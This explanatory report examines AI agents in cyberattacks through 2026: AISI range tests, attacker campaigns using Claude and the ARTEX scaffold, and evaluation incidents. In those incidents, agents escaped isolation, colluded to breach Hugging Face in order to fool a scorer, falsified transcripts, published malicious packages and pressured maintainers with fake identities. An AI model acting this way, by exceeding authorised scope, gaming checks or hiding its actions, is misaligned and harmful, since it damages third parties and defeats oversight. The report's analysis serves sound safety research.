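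The test network was small, with few machines and no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old servers. In a larger company, an agent would have more to search but also more chances to find a careless employee or a neglected machine. AISI also blocked internet access, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools, which probably made the task harder.

AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could improve on them. Zero Energy did not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than without one. Real attackers can combine their own skills with the model's, so a model that gets stuck alone could still be very useful to someone who knows how to get past the obstacle.

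Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, according to Help Net Security. But he does not consider the result proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports. These views are compatible, because a model that can't break into a well-defended bank may still be able to break into a mid-sized firm that installs fixes twice a year and doesn't monitor its network outside office hours.

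### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical", before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and in September it gave Astra that rating. It rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in November.

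OpenAI sets two conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- The model can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. Given only a goal, the models devised their own approach and carried it through against a hardened network. AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating for these reasons. The router error weakens that support slightly, because it removed the opening stage of the attack, so the models did not have to complete the full chain AISI had planned.

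The first condition is much harder to check with a range because it requires new exploits, for flaws nobody has reported, across many critical real-world systems. One model found a five-step route through AISI's own cloud platform, which is a real system, but this is only limited evidence because the route relied on configuration mistakes on a single platform rather than new exploits across many.

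"Hardened" is also a loose term. AISI applies it to Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra took over, though that network lacked Credential Guard, recent fixes and human defenders. The same model did not defeat the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. Both findings can be true if Irregular's targets had stronger protection. The difference suggests checking a target's defences before drawing conclusions from the label.

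### Where agents still fail

Irregular also tested individual skills, and its results suggest models are improving unevenly. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%, but its evasion score barely changed.

Agents may be weak at evasion because it gives them very little feedback. An agent that tests an exploit quickly finds out whether it works and can adjust. But an alert goes to a defender's screen, so the agent that set it off may learn nothing until somebody disconnects it. A range with no penalty for setting off alerts, such as The Last Ones, can't reveal this weakness.

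Agents also have trouble with unfamiliar software flaws. In OpenAI's own figures, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* discusses, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

The gap between 100% and 39% has at least two possible causes. The model's training data may have included public explanations of the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder. If the first cause explains most of the gap, the original score greatly overstates what the model can do with a flaw absent from that data. But 39% is still worrying for anyone who is slow to install fixes, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and a company three months behind may have several for an agent to try.

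Results can also vary widely between attempts, as they did across Mythos Preview's ten runs on The Last Ones. This matters most to an attacker who may get only one try before the defenders investigate. The Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy suggests that results may be becoming more consistent on small networks. By December, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on that range, so no comparable figures exist yet for other companies' models.

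### How long open-weight models lag behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Zero Energy test was run with safeguards off, which would be normal for an attacker using such a model. It therefore matters how soon open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones.

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. In mid-2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly on cyber tasks to leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

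GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in early September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models with similar cyber abilities to arrive during 2027.

These dates are less certain than they look. The lag describes how quickly open-weight models matched closed models that came before the big jumps of 2026. AISI warned that the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Zero Energy suggests that the Astra models made another one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that AISI and its US counterpart tested in July, was still behind the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. The lag could grow again if the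 developers of the closed models relied on far more computing power or on methods that others can't easily copy, though it had already shrunk once within a year.

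## What have attackers done with AI agents?

Attackers were using AI agents before open-weight models matched the Astra models. By autumn 2026, spies and thieves were breaking into banks, ministries and cloud services with cheaper models that would probably have failed AISI's hardest range. The two best-documented cases are a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and several campaigns in 2026 that used ARTEX, a free scaffold that works with almost any model.

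### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

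The group built its own scaffold, which divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also misled the model about the purpose of the work. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

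Anthropic gives two examples of how the agent and the operators shared the work:

| Task | Agent's time | Operator's time | What the operator decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | whether to use the exploit |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | which data to take |

To break in, Claude mapped the target's systems, found a flaw, wrote an exploit for it and checked that it would work. It then wrote up its findings and waited for approval. Once inside, it worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. To extract the database, it logged in, looked for high-privilege accounts, created a new account for later access, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

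People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final selection of data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In the two examples, the operator's share of the time works out to about 1% to 14%.

These percentages measure how much of the work the agent did, not how much control it had. An operator's two-minute decision about whether to attack a ministry matters more than any decision the agent makes during four hours of scanning. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That fairly describes the hours worked, but a person could have stopped the attack at each approval.

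Claude claimed access it didn't have, sometimes made up data, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic did not name the victims, publish logs, or release technical indicators, such as the network addresses the attackers used, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Outsiders therefore can't confirm how many intrusions succeeded. Anthropic also did not explain how it linked the attackers to China, so outsiders can't assess that claim.

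The 80–90% estimate is also hard to check. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. No person types that fast, so software was clearly choosing or at least sending the commands, but the pace is much weaker evidence for a particular percentage. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so its data would omit any time an operator spent planning the next step or testing a password by hand. The human share may well have been higher than the 10–20% the estimate implies.

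The campaign may also have been bigger than Anthropic could tell. Irregular points out that a capable group can spread its work across several AI providers, so each provider sees only a fragment that looks like routine security work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, since it argues in the same report that Claude's hacking skills make it crucial for defence. But it also admitted that spies had misused its product for real intrusions and that the product repeatedly produced made-up information. Those admissions make the general account more believable, but not the exact figures.

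Other companies that see a wide range of attacks reported less dramatic findings. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) said that people kept control over objectives and targeting in the uses of AI it had seen. Microsoft had seen some early experiments with agents, but these were "not yet observed at scale". In autumn 2026, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was still no evidence of hacking without a human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

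### ARTEX

GTG-1002 built its own scaffold, but attackers could already get one for free in 2025. That year, some claimed on underground forums that they had used HexStrike AI, an open-source scaffold that connects models to more than 150 security tools, iTnews reports. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published the AI framework ARTEX on the code-sharing website GitHub. It was meant for authorised penetration testing, but attackers were using it by August. The developer denied any involvement in the attacks and withdrew the code on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. The Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership in November and began selling a commercial version, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

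*偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, @IT's Japanese-language summary of Microsoft's analysis, describes how ARTEX divides the work between planning agents and working agents. The user defines the target, and a model breaks the task into goals that the system can check. A planning agent reads a shared record of the findings so far and issues a short instruction. A working agent carries it out with ordinary security tools and adds the result to the record. This cycle repeats until the agents achieve the goal or hit a preset limit.

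Several working agents can run at once. On the water company's network, one could examine the contractor portal while another tried the staff login.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user has to connect one. It can switch to another provider when the first reaches its usage limit. A model provider that blocks an attacker's account may therefore slow the attack without stopping it.

### The South Korean bank thefts

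One early ARTEX campaign hit South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026. The US security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money and probably worked alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker used ARTEX, running mainly on a cheap DeepSeek model, to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that trade in Korean data. The thefts exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

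Attackers got into one bank through a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and into another through a system that supports employees who work on their phones. Banks may spend much less on protecting systems like these than on protecting their main websites.

CrowdStrike's evidence is unusually direct because the attacker carelessly left folders on their own servers open to the internet. The folders contained ARTEX settings and records of Claude sessions.

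South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, iAfrica reports. The group allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. That case and the bank thefts are the best evidence that ARTEX helps attackers without government backing. Neither case shows how much ARTEX improved the attackers' abilities, because their skills before they used it are unknown.

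### ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to the outside IT firms that run computer systems for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, so it needs broad access to each customer's tenant, the customer's separate area within Microsoft 365. A single credential worked in the tenant of every customer that had approved the product, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). In October 2026, attackers obtained that credential. Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used ARTEX.

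Published figures for this attack range from 162 to more than 2,250 customers, because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Tenants | Counted by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted sign-ins | more than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity from the attackers' address | almost 1,000 | Huntress, a security firm |
| Successful sign-ins from that address | more than 300 | Huntress |
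| Confirmed unauthorised access by 16 October | 162 | Huntress |

The group tried to sign in to 2,250 tenants, but it is wrong to describe this as 2,250 breaches. Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX to "attempt to sign-in" to them, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. Press accounts of an FBI alert in November, such as the one in Infosecurity Magazine, then reported that the attack had opened up the 2,250 tenants. A later FBI statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*, refers to "attempted authentication", as Microsoft had.

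The figure of 162 is probably too low. It was an early count, and ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress had found over 300 successful sign-ins by 19 October. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers read or copied anything. A full count may never appear, because ConnectWise says it can't see inside its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

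The attack's most quoted speed, a peak of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, came from a separate episode of password guessing a few days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The figure is easy to misread because Microsoft mentioned it alongside the 2,250 tenants. In that earlier episode, the group made more than 151,000 guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations. All the guesses failed, and automatic account locks stopped almost 98% of them.

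It is unclear how much the agents contributed to the successful breaches. The sign-ins moved from one customer to the next in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which suggested to Huntress that a script was working from a list. Such a script doesn't need a language model. Microsoft says that ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, password guessing and misuse of application permissions, but the stolen credential probably mattered more than any of these. Nobody has publicly explained how the group got it.

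### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike has published better evidence of what the agents themselves did in another campaign. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, started using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. Within 11 days, one ARTEX installation had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence and semiconductor firms.

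The number of successful attacks is again uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). It also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. Nine is the safer figure, though the real total is very likely higher.

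Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because an agent can issue many commands while trying variations on a bad idea. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of token, but the comparison suggests that attackers can partly make up for a weaker model by running it for longer, if tokens are cheap enough.

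CrowdStrike also recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents orders in Chinese, for example to extract administrators' passwords. When the group attacked a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file of stolen digital keys, kept since 2022, that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent then found its own way between systems. It used the keys to read staff email, found network settings in one of the messages, and reached the internal network with another old key from the operator.

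### The FBI's alert

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX around the world since at least August. It said their targets included financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and legal services. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the FBI named no hospital or government department as a confirmed victim, so the list is better evidence of attempted attacks than of successful ones.

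The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and old services. That assessment closely fits the South Korean bank thefts.

Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese article, attributes that figure to Microsoft, so the FBI's alert does not independently confirm it. These intrusions were also among the fastest cases, and an attacker who already has a working credential can move quickly without AI. Microsoft has reported an even faster case, in which an agent went from searching public code for credentials to taking data from a cloud store in five minutes.

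The FBI also cited more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the screens from which users control the tool, that were publicly visible on the internet in early November. The Vanguard USA reports that the count came from the security company Censys. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that on 4 November Censys had found 1,465 machines with such consoles but only about 815 separate installations. At the same ratio, 1,600 consoles would mean roughly 900 installations. Some of these belong to legitimate researchers. The total also excludes attackers who kept their consoles private, which competent attackers would do.

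DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the installations that attackers controlled. The FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, their low cost and a lack of visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. How long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore matters less for this kind of attack than it might seem, because a model well behind GPT-6 Astra can still be good enough to find a neglected supplier portal.

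By late November, Microsoft had seen six named groups using ARTEX, some linked to China or North Korea. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* also connects the tool to data thefts at three US intelligence agencies and an attack on two European Commission apps. These links need better confirmation because nobody has identified the attackers in the intelligence agency cases and the article gives the wrong year for ARTEX's release.

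### What people still did

In every case with detailed public evidence, a person chose the goal. GTG-1002's operators approved each escalation, and Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand and started using an agent about two weeks later. The agent took over the most powerful administrator accounts in three to four days, according to the security company Kaspersky.

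The human operators probably stayed involved because the models needed help when they got stuck or made false claims, or because the operators wanted to control which ministry they attacked and how much risk they took. Checking a password that Claude claimed to have found is an example of help, and approving the theft of particular files is an example of control. Better models would need less help, but a spy agency would probably still want to choose its targets.

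The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, including old keys, exposed credentials and neglected web services. Microsoft says ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques, and writes in a summary that groups used it to "accelerate their existing workflows". Meyers similarly told Korean reporters that the main danger was greater speed and scale, and that organisations with good visibility and round-the-clock monitoring could still detect the attacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

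AI agents may have changed the number of targets per operator even more than the speed of attacks. CrowdStrike believes that ARTEX probably let one person use more techniques against more organisations at once than they could by hand, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. It counted about 45 attacks involving agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of that increase may come from investigators learning what to look for.

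### When attackers run their own models

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI models. CrowdStrike, for instance, followed its account of Vapor Panda with advice to install software such as its own. The companies' reports can be checked against each other to a limited extent. Huntress and Microsoft separately reported the misuse of ConnectWise's credentials, and ConnectWise accepted that a group aligned with the Chinese state was probably responsible, though partly because of information from Microsoft. The FBI also relied on outside researchers for some of its figures, so a claim that appears in several reports may come from a single source.

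Agents' false claims also make the attackers' records less reliable. In autumn 2026, Amazon's decoy systems captured records from ARTEX agents, including some from an operation that used stolen keys to pay for its own computation. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. An investigator who finds "administrator access obtained" in a transcript still has to check the victim's network, because the agent may have been wrong.

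Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's servers. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, no model developer sees the requests, and nobody can close the account. Investigators can then learn about the attack only from the victim's network, decoys or the attacker's mistakes. Vapor Panda may have run models this way, which could have cut its costs substantially, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

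The known cases are probably not typical. ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity, and the NCSC said in November that agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed", though it warned that later ones may be built for stealth. The attacker in South Korea left session records on open servers. Attacks by a patient group with a private model and a scaffold that is harder to detect would be much harder to count. Even a victim that noticed the intrusion might be unable to tell whether a person or an agent had chosen the commands.

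## When have agents attacked systems nobody told them to attack?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations that no person had picked as a target. Most of the well-documented cases happened during security tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI. The testers had told the agents to hack a practice system and had turned off the filters that normally block such work, but the agents went on to attack organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

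### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and recover a flag. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with the internet or with each other.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they began to reply. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 90% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

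Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer apparently checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and got full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool that check.

By then the agents had broken out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. They thought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the message board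 for at least four hours when the attack began.

OpenAI reported in August that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to groups of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data. They went from the first machine to administrator access in less than 13 hours. They misused a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud provider, and a user's account at another service that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

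OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board, but the on-call team decided not to stop the test, according to the article. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It paused some tests, fixed the problem it had found and resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a break-in three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its systems, which agents had also attacked.

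Most of the agents had stopped before Hugging Face shut them out. A large share stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and by then all 11 agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped too. METR doesn't know why. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how far the agents could have gone.

METR's account has limits too. Its three investigators, one of them from the research organisation Redwood Research, had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements seem to conflict,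 though OpenAI and METR may be referring to different logs.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into three real organisations across six of those runs. Irregular had built the exercises, which asked Claude to recover a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open, and the prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

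| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional one, including credentials and several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that installed malicious software it had published, then a security firm's database | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
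| Internal research model (one run) | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Continued at first, then stopped |

In the Mythos 5 run, the model found instructions in the fictional company's files to install a software package that did not exist. Without anyone suggesting it, the model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Registering there required an email address, so Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number to open an email account, and looked for money to pay for the number. When that failed, it found another email provider and published the package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then one of the 15 systems had leaked the security firm's credentials.

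In its first assessment, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage. Its later assessment adds that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account did not mention. It also describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others, but doesn't think it was more severe.

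Neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the intrusion. These attacks might have stayed unknown for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic has since screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though it used Claude to review those its first filter flagged.

An OpenAI model made much the same mistake as Opus 4.7 in Irregular's test environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site. It exploited a basic weakness there, then used credentials it found. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

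### AISI's 122 runs

From 25 to 28 July, agents that AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's comparison of seven models on two cyber ranges. The agents had to take over three connected simulated networks and recover a flag. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

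The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, so this was not an escape. They did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's other systems. But AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, and it had not expected agents to use the internet against real people.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. An agent blocked by a technical barrier may therefore try to get a person to help it.

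Mythos 5 also sent real people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in a secure sandbox. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a digital key that another developer's agent had left in public, so agents from different companies can help each other in this way without intending to.

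AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent, and an agent that found another agent's accounts had an easier start. Both rates are far higher than the one Anthropic first reported, which was six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But every AISI agent had open internet access, and AISI counted lesser actions as well as break-ins.

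AISI later found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, in simulations where the model could not harm anyone real. Published figures put Astra's unsanctioned activity at 60 of 499 challenges, or about 12%, and at 29.2% of runs. The percentages could differ because the model attempted some challenges more often than others or because the figures cover different sets of tests. Neither is an estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

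### Impossible tasks

The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Training had rewarded some models for persisting by any available means, tasks with no legitimate solution gave them a reason to look for an illegitimate one, and loose instructions left more methods open to them. A mistaken belief that the targets were fictional probably contributed to some of the Anthropic incidents, but it can't explain the attack on Hugging Face.

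Impossible tasks help explain which agents looked for another way to succeed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, though ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit with the specified flaw.

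But many agents with impossible tasks did not join in. If OpenAI had spread even 20,000 agents evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, far more than the 1,200 that used the board. An agent can also report that its task is impossible.

AISI's runs partly test this explanation. In a number of them, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, agents went beyond the scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Impossible tasks therefore make unrequested attacks more likely but aren't necessary for them.

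### Persistence learned in training

OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to use the message board. This may also be because agents that run longer have more time to come across the board.

OpenAI's review of the model's training is stronger evidence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe off-limits infrastructure increasingly often over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication by the agents also rose sharply.

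Agents also asked other agents for help during training. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and agents that found such notes began to add their own. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents cooperated through an official tool. By July, the research model had probably learned to look for shortcuts, and for other agents when it got stuck.

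This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack best. Anthropic looked for a similar origin for Mythos 5's behaviour but found no single root cause. It did find cases during training where the model interpreted evidence to suit itself, but these did not become more frequent as training went on.

### Belief that the setting was fictional

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and in its reasoning (the text a model writes before it acts) it often described the real internet as part of the exercise. Security exercises also contain realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove that a target is real.

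Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. To check, its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Mythos 5 had attacked mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

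Other tests suggested that the belief was partly an excuse. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In the original run, the model had even taken the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing.

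The other Claude models fit the explanation to different degrees. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly decided it was using a complete replica. It stopped its attack once it realised its mistake, which suggests the belief mattered. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise.

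Belief in a fictional setting explains little about why agents attacked Hugging Face. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". METR searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found none in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. AISI says the evidence about what the agents believed in its own incident is mixed.

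### Missing limits

None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were off limits. This seems to have mattered a great deal for Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it. Naming the permitted targets in the prompt might have prevented that incident, though the internet connection would still have been open.

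OpenAI's experiments after the attack suggest that instructions can have a large effect on its models too. OpenAI measured how often agents compromised off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the agents had the scaffold and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. These results are preliminary and don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the scaffold.

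But some of the agents ignored clear limits. The ExploitGym instructions allowed only one method, and the agents discussed this rule at length while they looked for ways round it. AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. It did not say how they could use the internet, because AISI had thought that models trained to behave well would not need such instructions. Clear limits probably reduce unrequested attacks, but a developer can't rely on them alone when an agent has a strong reason to break them.

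### Misaligned aims

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. A model can be misaligned because it has a goal of its own, such as gaining power, or because it pursues its assigned goal in ways its developers would forbid.

There is little evidence that the agents had goals of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the peak hour for new agents. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail, but they fit what the agents did with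 their access.

There is much better evidence that agents used means they recognised as wrong. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents sometimes held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have been social engineering. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

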